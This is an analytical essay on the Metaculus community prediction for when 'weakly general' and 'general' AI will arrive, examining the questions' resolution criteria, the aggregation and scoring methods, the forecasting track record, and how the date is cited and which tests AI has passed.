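# The Metaculus Community Prediction as an estimate of when AGI will arrive

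## The two questions and how Metaculus calculates a date

Metaculus is a public website where anyone with an account can forecast future events and build up a record of accuracy. Two of its questions deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The general AI question asks when someone will first announce a "general" AI system. The weak AI question asks the same about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests. Metaculus combines users' forecasts on each question into a Community Prediction, and people often quote the resulting date as an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

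On 6 December 2026, the median date on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. This means the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that some system would meet the question's conditions by then. The median alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. On 26 October, when the median was 8 November 2030, Metaculus also listed the dates with a 25% and a 75% chance, which were 26 March 2028 and October 2036. For the weak AI question that day, the median was 3 September 2027, and the 25% and 75% dates were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The median for the general AI question moved almost seven months earlier between 26 October and 6 December, and it has moved considerably more since 2020.

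### Who forecasts, and for what reward

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. It resembles a prediction market, but users enter their probabilities directly instead of trading. They need no expertise in AI. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, great forecasters often come from fields unrelated to predicting the future. Bots can forecast too, but Metaculus leaves them out of the Community Prediction by default.

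Unlike an opinion poll, Metaculus scores its forecasters on their accuracy. A question "resolves" when Metaculus settles the answer, and each forecaster's basic score is then the natural logarithm of the probability they had put on what happened. On a date question the chance of any exact instant is zero, so Metaculus uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true date. Because of the logarithm, forecasters can expect the best score when they enter the probability they believe. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who believes that an event has an 80% chance can expect 28 points from entering 80% and only 21 from entering 90%. Metaculus rescales the basic score into a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a flat spread of probability over the whole range, and a Peer score, which compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question.

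Neither stops people from copying the crowd. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argued that, under the points system Metaculus then used, a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median "with no thought". Metaculus retired those points as its main score in late 2023, but because the Community Prediction beats most individuals, copying it still earns a positive Peer score. Many tournament questions temporarily hide the crowd's forecast for this reason. On an ordinary question the hidden period is short, and on the weak AI question it seems to have lasted two days, in January 2020. Nearly everyone who has forecast since then could see the crowd's date first, unless they had switched it off in their settings.

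A more basic difficulty with the AGI questions is that the scores are tiny and arrive very late. The general AI question is due to close on 24 December 2199 and the weak one on 1 January 2200. Metaculus averages a score over the whole period from opening to scheduled close, and if a question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Suppose a system meets the general criteria on 15 April 2030. A user who joined on 6 December 2026 would have had a forecast standing for 3.4 of the question's 179 years. The best possible Baseline score on a question of this type is 183, so even if that user had entered the best forecast the site allows and held it throughout, they would score only between three and four points, compared with a median of 14 on such questions.

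The zeros discourage users from entering forecasts they don't believe. For example, a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the end. Without the zeros, a user could gain by entering nearly 100% at first and lowering it later. The rule may not have been designed for a 179-year question, and it gives users little reason to keep a forecast on one up to date.

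Metaculus scores forecasts only after a question resolves, and neither of these has resolved. Metaculus argues that its forecasters deserve trust because they see how their forecasts did and improve. But someone who in 2020 entered 2045 for general AI has not received a score for it, so they developed any forecasting skill they have on other questions.

### Where the questions came from

Aguirre opened the weak AI question on 18 January 2020, under the user name Anthony. According to the background text of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023), he wanted the Metaculus crowd to narrow down the estimates in published surveys of experts, which disagreed wildly. In one survey, half of the AI researchers put a 50% chance on "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought the chance would not reach 50% until 2100 or later. In another, the middle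 half of the combined forecast stretched from 2040 to well past 2100.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett opened the general AI question seven months later, on 23 August 2020, with harder tests. Neither question's title now contains the term AGI, but the web address of Barnett's question still includes the words "date of artificial general intelligence", and a companion question on Metaculus is about how many months will pass between "a (weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI. This wording gives readers some encouragement to treat the two dates as dates for AGI.

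### What a system has to do

Each question comes with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when it has an answer and what the answer is. Both define an AI system as "a single unified software system" that can pass four tests. For the weak AI question the tests are these:

- **Conversation.** The system passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize. In that contest judges exchanged typed messages with hidden partners and tried to tell the programs from the people.
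- **Common sense.** It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "the vase would not go in the crate because it was too wide", the reader has to work out that "it" means the vase.
- **Mathematics.** It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It has to work from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
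- **A video game.** It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The general AI question keeps the Turing test, makes it much harder, and replaces the rest:

- **Conversation.** The system reliably passes a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, with images and audio files as well as text. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to unmask the machine.
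- **Robotics.** Given suitable hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- **Knowledge.** It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects from law to physics.
- **Programming.** It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of coding tasks, and only its first answer to each one counts.

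The Turing test and the car test each require only one demonstration. Metaculus' administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed, so the criteria depend partly on judgment and not only on the percentages.

Older copies of the criteria set a stricter knowledge test, requiring at least 75% on every subject as well as a 90% average. The text of 15 March 2026, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces, requires only the average. Metaculus tries to avoid such edits once people have begun to forecast, because a change of meaning can hurt the scores of those who forecast under the old wording. This edit probably matters little, since a system that averages 90% is unlikely to do very badly on many subjects, and the Turing test and the car task look much harder. Still, forecasts made before and after the edit are about slightly different events.

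The system must also be "unified". Metaculus explains this by example, in wording that the researcher Andy Matuschak quotes in his public notes. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on a question-and-answer task, or describe its progress and identify objects while it builds the model Ferrari. This requirement is meant to rule out a set of specialised programs presented as one system. If one company's system passes the exams and another company's robot builds the Ferrari, the question stays open. Each of the four tests might therefore be passed years before any single system passes all of them. People disagree about whether a system that did so would be AGI.

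Metaculus resolves each question to the date on which a system met the criteria, even if it makes that decision later.

### From 1,900 forecasts to one date

Metaculus users forecast a date by shaping a curve of probability over time. One slider sets the position of the peak, and others set the spread. Someone who thinks that general AI will come either very soon or not for fifty years can combine up to five curves and weight each one. Users can also put probability beyond the end of the range. In February 2025, Metaculus showed 1.7% of the crowd's probability on the general AI question lying after December 2199.

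To combine the curves, Metaculus first keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest (N). Forecast number n then gets a weight of

w(n) = e^(√n − √N)

which makes the newest forecast worth 1 and every older one worth less. Five imaginary forecasters show what this does. To keep the arithmetic simple, each of them puts all their probability on a single year.

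| Order | Forecast | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 2045 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 2040 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2036 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2032 | 0.79 |
| 5 (newest) | 2030 | 1.00 |

The weights add up to 3.12, so the median is the year at which the running total passes half of that, 1.56. The earliest year, 2030, contributes 1.00, and 2032 brings the total to 1.79, so the weighted median is 2032. With equal weights it would be 2036.

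Now suppose the first forecaster returns and presses the button that Metaculus provides for reaffirming an old forecast. The forecast is still 2045, but it is now the newest, so it has a weight of 1 and the other four each drop a place. The weighted median goes from 2032 to 2036, even though nobody has changed their mind.

With 1,900 forecasts, any one person has little effect, but recent forecasts get much more weight than older ones. Metaculus' rule of thumb is that a substantial change takes new or updated forecasts from about √N people, which here means 44. By the formula, those 44 would hold about 40% of the total weight, and the newest 60 or so, about 3% of all forecasters, would hold half.

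*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, explains that "recent" here refers to a forecast's place in the order of forecasts, not to its age. If sixty people forecast in the week after a big product launch, the combined weight of all earlier forecasts falls to about half of the total. If nobody forecasts for a year, a year-old forecast keeps its full weight. Metaculus withdraws stale forecasts, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. That is sensible on most questions, but on these two it is about 18 years, so a forecast from 2020 could stand until 2038 without its owner looking at it again.

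The last step is to merge the weighted curves and find the date at which the result reaches 50%. Accounts differ on how Metaculus merges them. Metaculus describes the Community Prediction in general terms as a median of users' forecasts weighted by recency, without treating date questions separately, while *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* described it in 2021 as a weighted average. The two methods agree for the five forecasters above because each of them named a single year, but they can give different dates for real curves. Suppose three equally weighted users give general AI a 55%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The median is 50%, which puts the date at the end of 2030, but the average is 38%, so an averaged curve reaches 50% only after that. A minority with very long timelines therefore makes the date later if Metaculus averages the curves, whereas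 if it takes medians, the only part of each user's curve that matters is the date at which it reaches 50%.

Either way, the published figure is the median of the combined forecast, and extreme values have little effect on a median. This is mostly an advantage. The 1.7% of probability beyond 2199 would make an average date almost three years later, but it hardly changes the median. It can also be a drawback. *Metaculus and medians* objected that the headline median in a forecast of a number of deaths was four to seven times too low for the author's purposes. Someone who has to prepare for AGI might likewise care less about the median of November 2030 than about the 25% chance, in the same October forecast, that a system would meet the criteria by late March 2028.

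One of the October figures looks like a mistake, because the middle half for the weak AI question began on 23 September 2026, a month before Metaculus displayed it. Taken literally, the crowd gave a better than one in four chance that some system had already met the criteria, even though the question was still open. Some forecasters may believe this and be waiting for a formal demonstration or a ruling. Others may have entered forecasts centred on 2025 or 2026 some years ago and never updated them. The recency weights reduce the influence of these old forecasts but don't remove it, and the Community Prediction alone can't show how much of that probability comes from each group.

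## The case for citing the forecast, and who cites it

People who cite the Metaculus date argue that anyone who needs an estimate has to get it from somewhere, and that the other sources have problems too. They seldom claim that the date is reliable. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of forecasters and finds weaknesses in all of them. The heads of AI companies see the next models before anyone else, but they also have money to raise. Published AI researchers know the technology, but being good at one type of algorithm doesn't make someone good at judging where the whole field is going. Metaculus users are practised forecasters, and as a crowd they have done well on near-term political and economic events.

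The format is another reason to cite the forecast. Anyone can look up the forecast, read its conditions and see how the date has moved. Metaculus also gives the 25% and 75% dates alongside the median. Because it publishes the conditions in advance, readers can later check whether its forecasters were wrong. That is harder to do with a chief executive who expects "AGI" in a few years and never defines it.

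Surveys of AI researchers do worse on several of these points. In a large survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the answers depended heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, reports that the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Even under a single definition, the phrasing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Survey answers also become outdated quickly. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

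In *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, Max Roser of Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and data on global problems, argues that people who build a technology may be poor at predicting it. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for 50 years, two years before the brothers flew. But research on forecasting has found that groups with good incentives and feedback can be surprisingly accurate.

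Sarma and colleagues also argue that surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the signal. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent. Metaculus users can read the surveys and the models before they forecast, so some of the same evidence may be counted twice.

The complaint that surveys are infrequent is also somewhat weaker than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) every month, though it rarely repeats a question. It asked about AGI in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this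 happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. To count as AGI in the survey, AI must outdo strong professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, so the panel's dates and the Metaculus date refer to different things. Still, someone who has only seen "2030" probably wouldn't guess that another group of practised forecasters had given a date nearly twenty years later.

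### How the number spread

Several reviews of AI timelines cited the forecast as it stood in the autumn of 2022. In one of them, staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divided the forecasts into those based on explicit models and those based on people's judgment, and weighted each group separately. Among the five judgment-based forecasts, they gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23, behind Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records (0.40), but well ahead of a survey of 738 AI researchers (0.08). These weights are shares of the judgment-based group, not of the whole review.

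Epoch AI included the most important caveats when it cited the forecast. It said it was unclear how accurate Metaculus users are on long-term AI questions, and it reported the spread as well as the median. At the time, the community gave a 10% chance of general AI by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2193. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares forecasts from a tournament with other estimates. It quotes both Metaculus questions and labels one "weak AGI" and the other "strong AGI".

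Roser's article probably brought the date to a wider audience, since the World Economic Forum republished it. Roser wrote that the 315 Metaculus forecasters "are not experts in AI", and warned that the article's sources defined the technology in very different ways. The headline still presented the article as what "experts" see. Others left out this distinction. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity (2024)* lists the Metaculus median in a table of "expert opinions", although it gives the question's full title and notes that the forecast keeps changing. An explainer called *When do experts think human level AI will be created* did much the same, and a reader objected that it made Metaculus look like a collection of expert predictions.

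The most misleading use was a 2023 headline in The Decoder, a technology news site: *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It was based on the weak AI question, whose median was then January 2026. The word "weak" appears in the article's first sentence, and the much later date for the general system appears further down, but a reader who saw only the headline would have missed both. The article also made the tests sound broader than they are. It described the weak system as one that can do "all the tasks that a typical college graduate can easily perform", when the question sets four specific tests, and it referred to the general question's model Ferrari as a car. The weak question was still open after January 2026. This doesn't show that the forecast was bad, since a median is only a 50% chance, but it does show the risk of presenting a median as a prediction in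 a headline.

*Timelines to AGI*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, also uses the easier question. It keeps the word "weak" but puts the date under a heading about "AGI or superintelligent AI".

Newer citations are more prone to being out of date. 80,000 Hours gives the February 2026 forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. A chart caption on the same page puts AGI five years away, and the summary table uses a figure from January 2025, when the 25% date was 2027. By December 2026 the median had moved to April 2030, about three years earlier than the February figure. The article is otherwise the most careful of those that quote the date, and it objects to both the definition and the selection of forecasters. Sarma and colleagues quote a similar fall in the forecast time to AGI, from 50 years to five, and say that the direction of the change is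 more trustworthy than any precise date.

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, plots Metaculus's forecast beside those of 14 other forecasters, mostly named researchers, at four points between 2023 and April 2026. The chart is meant to show when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that this definition only loosely matches what some of the researchers were forecasting. It only loosely matches Metaculus's general AI question too, since that question includes a robotics test and sets no limit on cost.

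| Cited by | Forecast from | Median for the weak question | Median for the general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 11 October 2022 | | 2039 |
| *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* | 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Roser | November 2022 | | 2040 |
| The Decoder | 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* | May 2024 | | 2032 |
| 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | | 2033 |
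| PauseAI | undated | 2027 | |

Most of those who cite the forecast are research groups and writers who already follow AI forecasting. Examples from major newspapers or government reports are hard to find, and no leader of an AI laboratory is known to have cited it. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes closest, but it cites a different Metaculus question, on whether an AI will pass a Turing test by 2029. The community prediction on that question rose from 26% in May 2020 to 80% in October 2024.

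### The record on AI questions

People who vouch for Metaculus usually cite its record across all subjects. Its record on AI is weaker, and in 2023 an outside analyst and Metaculus disagreed about how much weaker.

They measured it with the Brier score, which applies to yes-or-no questions:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecaster's probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, and random percentages average 0.33.

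The analyst, Vasco Grilo, used data from March 2023 in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. On Metaculus' own track-record page, the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.126 across all subjects, but 0.237 on questions in the "artificial intelligence" category. Both figures average over the whole time each question was open. Grilo described the AI result as close to random. He also compared it with a harder benchmark than the 0.25 scored by always answering 50%. About 37% of the yes-or-no questions in that category had resolved yes, so someone who entered 37% on every one would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but a rough guess at it would have scored nearly as well.

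Metaculus replied that the category contained only some of its AI questions. Three of its staff pooled four AI categories, which gave them 64 resolved yes-or-no questions with over 10,000 forecasts, and the score improved to 0.207. They also pointed out that a score just below 0.25 need not mean the forecasters were ignorant. For events that have a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, and it scores 0.21 on average. They then simulated a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction, in which events given a 70% chance happened 70% of the time. It still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs.

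Metaculus is right that its score of 0.207 on AI questions is better than a coin flip's, but it is only 17% better, and much worse than the site's average of 0.126 on all subjects. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most. That may well be true, but then readers should also trust its AI forecasts less than its other ones. The 64 questions are too few to either rule out or demonstrate perfect calibration, and Metaculus doesn't claim that they demonstrate it. Its staff got a better score, 0.182, from a separate forecast that gives more weight to people with good records, but the AGI date that people quote is the ordinary Community Prediction.

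The results were more encouraging for questions with a range of possible answers, which include date questions. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which treats a forecast curve as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts (will it happen before 2030, before 2031, and so on) and averages their Brier scores. On 88 resolved questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat spread of probability over the allowed range. Metaculus put the chance that luck alone would erase that lead at under 0.1%.

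The second result is more relevant because the general AI question has this format. But the 88 questions mix dates with other quantities, and Metaculus did not report results for dates separately. A flat spread is also easy to beat when the range is wide. On the general AI question, its median would be about 2110, and almost anyone who follows AI could improve on that.

A record built only from resolved questions also leaves out many forecasts that expected an event too early. A question that asks when something will happen usually resolves when it happens, so people who expected it too late get a bad score right away, while those who expected it too early can wait decades for theirs. In 2023 the crowd put half of its probability on the weak AI question on dates before January 2026, and none of that has yet counted against anyone.

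### Whether forecasters have been too slow

Both analyses predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. Newer comparisons don't include Metaculus itself, but they show how other groups of forecasters and experts have fared. Epoch AI examined a survey in which 421 people, many of them fairly new to AI work, had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel predicted METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete with 80% success. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results.

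| Forecast | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
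| Time horizon, end of 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters, according to Todd | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024, according to Todd | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Most of the forecasts that missed underestimated AI progress. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and so has some interest in this conclusion, but the article also lists several of Todd's own forecasts as too slow. However, Epoch AI's group overestimated how worried the public would become about AI, and most forecasters correctly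 expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The Metaculus date may be too late as well, but these forecasts are weaker evidence of that than they seem. Most of them were about benchmark scores and revenues, where forecasters could extend a recent trend. There is no such trend for the general AI question, which requires one system to both pass a long adversarial Turing test and build a model car.

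People can also agree about the next year of benchmarks and disagree about AGI by decades, because they differ on what the benchmarks mean. Epoch AI could check this because its survey also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who answered 2030 or earlier did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who gave later dates, so accuracy on those questions is little help in deciding whose AGI date to believe.

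Forecasters with the best records also disagree about when AGI will arrive. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. In 2023, Samotsvety gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT launched between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's members knew more about AI, which may explain much of the gap. Both groups earned their reputations by forecasting near-term events, so we can't use those reputations to tell which AGI forecast was more accurate.

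A long-range record would be more useful, but when Grilo looked in March 2023, only eight of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, on any subject, had a forecast from five years before they resolved. There must be more by now, and the median forecast for general AI is only a little over three years away. But in October 2026 the crowd gave a one-in-four chance that it would arrive after October 2036, and a record made up mostly of short-term questions doesn't help much in judging that part of the forecast.

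## Whether the questions measure the arrival of AGI

80,000 Hours considers the four general tests both too strict and too lax as a definition of AGI. It calls them too strict because one tests robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI. A system might do remote jobs or help with scientific research before it could build a model Ferrari. It calls them too lax because none requires a system to work towards a goal over a long period or to have a new scientific idea, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

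Nearly every task on both lists is also short. An exam question takes a person minutes, and the harder Turing test takes two hours. The model car probably takes longest, but it comes with instructions. AI can be very good at short tasks and still poor at long ones. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, gave AI about a 20% chance of organising a wedding for 100 guests by the end of the year. By August, several AI systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but AI was still far from being able to organise the wedding, and it was unclear whether it could manage a child's birthday party. According to the blog, this was because AI agents lacked the reliability and judgment for a real project of that size.

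Recent results in mathematics complicate the complaint about scientific ideas. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. These results don't count towards resolving either question. The weak AI question is still open, partly because its criteria include an Atari game from the 1980s.

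People raised this objection as early as April 2022, when the median for the weak AI question fell by six years. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, took the drop as a reason to prepare for AGI arriving soon. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, warned in a comment that the question covered four tasks that were "already almost solved", and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work. Leong had already conceded in a footnote that the criteria weren't quite what people usually mean by AGI, but argued that a forecasting contest needs objective criteria and that an AI that met these would have immense implications anyway.

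The first defence is a good one. If the question were just when "AGI" would arrive, forecasters would disagree about the answer even after the event, and Metaculus couldn't score them. The second depends on how the system was developed. If a developer builds a general system and it happens to pass four unrelated tests, it can probably do many other things too. But a company could meet the "unified" requirement by training a single model on exactly these four tasks, perhaps for the publicity, and that model might be good at little else.

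Barnett, who wrote the general AI question, later wrote another. He described his earlier definition as out of date and the new one as clearer and more thorough. The new question has a single test, a Turing test of at least two hours in which all the judges and human participants are experts on current AI and how it fails. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money market on the year AGI arrives, refers traders to a question by Barnett for how to run such a test. The newer version removes the robotics problem and makes the conversation harder to fake, but two hours of conversation still reveal little about whether a system could do a month's work.

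### Which tests AI has passed

| Question | Test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Loebner-type Turing test | Passed in short chats; disputed whether those count |
| Weak | Winograd schemas | Passed, by most accounts |
| Weak | SAT mathematics | Score reached; limit on training data unconfirmed |
| Weak | Montezuma's Revenge | No known run by a general model |
| General | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | No known pass |
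| General | Model car | No known pass |
| General | MMLU | Passed |
| General | APPS | Probably within reach; no known qualifying result |

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, has judged progress on the weak question more generously. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that, in a post on X on 14 February 2026, he counted three of the question's four tests as passed, with only the Atari game left. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires one system to pass all four tests, and these are three different models, though that may not matter much because newer models are better than all three. Two of the three passes are also open to challenge.

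The GPT-4.5 result came from five-minute chats with judges who weren't AI experts. Metaculus' administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests asked the programs Winograd-style questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this was the hardest of the four weak tests because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the system fail. A well-informed judge could also easily identify a commercial chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, since it will refuse and explain its principles at length, which few people would do. A developer would probably have to build or adapt a model specifically to pass the test.

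A five-minute test with ordinary judges is doubtful evidence for the weak question and hardly any evidence for the general one, which calls for a two-hour test. In two hours a judge can return to earlier answers, send pictures and audio, and follow up on anything that seems odd. Current models may be able to pass such a test, but no one is known to have run one and published a pass.

The SAT requirement is hard to verify because the question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in a model's training data. GPT-4 scored well above the 75th percentile in 2023, but the question specifies exams from about 2015 to 2020. Old exams are easy to find on the web, and developers train their models on huge amounts of web text, so most models probably exceeded the limit. Developers rarely publish what they trained on, so outsiders can't confirm that a model stayed under it.

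For Montezuma's Revenge, the best evidence comes from other games. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June 2026 after about 50 hours of play. In September an enthusiast had GPT-6 Astra complete Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra模型自主通关3D解谜游戏《传送门》* (2026) that the run took 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571 at OpenAI's normal prices. The game stayed paused while the model thought, and the model received the player's position as well as screenshots. The enthusiast said the run shouldn't be treated as a standardised benchmark.

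The Atari test is stricter in one way, because the system has to play from the screen alone. The criterion counts hours of play, so it is unclear whether the system could pause to think. It is also unclear what "learning" the game means for a model that has probably read several walkthroughs. Still, these models can learn games they haven't seen before. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model keeping compact notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans as it played unfamiliar games. A current model could quite possibly explore all 24 rooms if someone set it up to try.

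The robotics test looks further off. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes two rounds of an experiment with a four-legged robot. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks at all by itself, and people working with it took 181 minutes to complete the full set. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, did all but one in under ten minutes. This is fast progress for a general-purpose model and shows that one system can both write essays and control a robot. But it failed to reposition a ball, and assembling a model car takes much finer handling.

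The two written tests are the easy part of the general question. OpenAI's o1 model scored above 90% on MMLU in 2024. It is harder to tell whether AI has met the APPS requirement, because developers now mostly report results on newer, harder coding tests. Todd notes that AI had reached 53% on one of these, LiveCodeBench Pro, by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected a much lower score even by the end of 2026. A model that can do this would probably score 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS at the first attempt, but someone would have to run the test to confirm it.

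### How a test nobody runs can hold a question open

When Aguirre and Barnett opened the questions in 2020, AI was bad at most of these tasks, and it was reasonable to assume that researchers would report when it improved. But the Loebner contest no longer takes place, and a company with a new model gains little from running a five-year-old coding test or an Atari game. A system might therefore be able to pass every weak test for a year or more without anyone demonstrating it.

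According to Metaculus, the weak AI question can resolve on a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system meets the criteria, so a developer wouldn't have to run all the tests in public. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The developer would still have to make a specific statement about Atari games and the number of SAT papers in the system's training data, and no developer seems to have done so.

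*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about AI agents that use computers, argued that the weak question seems to have been "resolved in spirit" since 2020, and that Montezuma's Revenge keeps it open. That overrates the systems of 2020, which needed one program for language and another for games. The claim is more reasonable for the models of 2026.

If forecasters see the problem this way, the weak AI date is partly a forecast of when someone will bother to run the tests. Its recent history fits this. The Metaculus median was 14 October 2026 in March 2025, 17 October 2027 that autumn, and 23 June 2028 on 20 June 2026. In less than 16 months it moved 20 months later, while AI improved faster than nearly everyone in Todd's comparison had expected. In March 2026 Mollick cited a post by Stefan Schubert and pointed out that forecasters now expected "weak AGI" later than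 they had before ChatGPT, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026).

We should expect some of this delay just because the question has stayed open. Suppose forecasters think the question has the same chance of being settled in each month that it remains open. In March 2025 the median was about 19 months away, and it would stay about 19 months away until the question was settled. By 20 June 2026 it would have reached the beginning of February 2028. The passage of time could therefore explain more than 15 of the 20 months without anyone becoming more pessimistic.

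But if AI's capabilities were the main obstacle, rapid progress should have raised the monthly chance and shortened the wait. Instead, the wait grew from 19 months to 24. This suggests that many forecasters saw some other obstacle, and the missing demonstrations are an obvious candidate.

The later date for the weak AI question doesn't prove that forecasters were responding to its Atari and SAT requirements. 80,000 Hours found that the median for the general AI question, which has neither requirement, also moved two years later in the year to February 2026. Forecasters may have become less optimistic about AI as a whole, or different people may have been forecasting. Between June and October 2026, the weak AI date moved almost ten months earlier, to 3 September 2027, although nobody is known to have run the Atari test. Forecasters may have thought that new models made a demonstration more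 likely, or they may not have been thinking about the Atari game at all.

### Whether forecasters answer the written question

A forecaster who wants a good score should predict when the written criteria will be met. But the criteria are long, the question is about "general AI", and the score is tiny and may be years away. A forecaster could easily read the title, think about AGI in general, and enter a date.

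Some people clearly read the criteria. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. That market was due to resolve on the agreement of "industry experts", so the trader may have had the Metaculus criteria in mind rather than the market's own. But Metaculus also lets users propose and vote on "key factors" that could move a forecast. In the autumn of 2025, the top five for the weak AGI question included a Chinese war over Taiwan, export controls on computer hardware and, with 22 votes, an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna. None of the five mentioned Montezuma's Revenge, the SAT or a Turing test. Some entries were obviously jokes, and the people who vote on key factors may not be the ones who forecast, so I wouldn't read much into the list.

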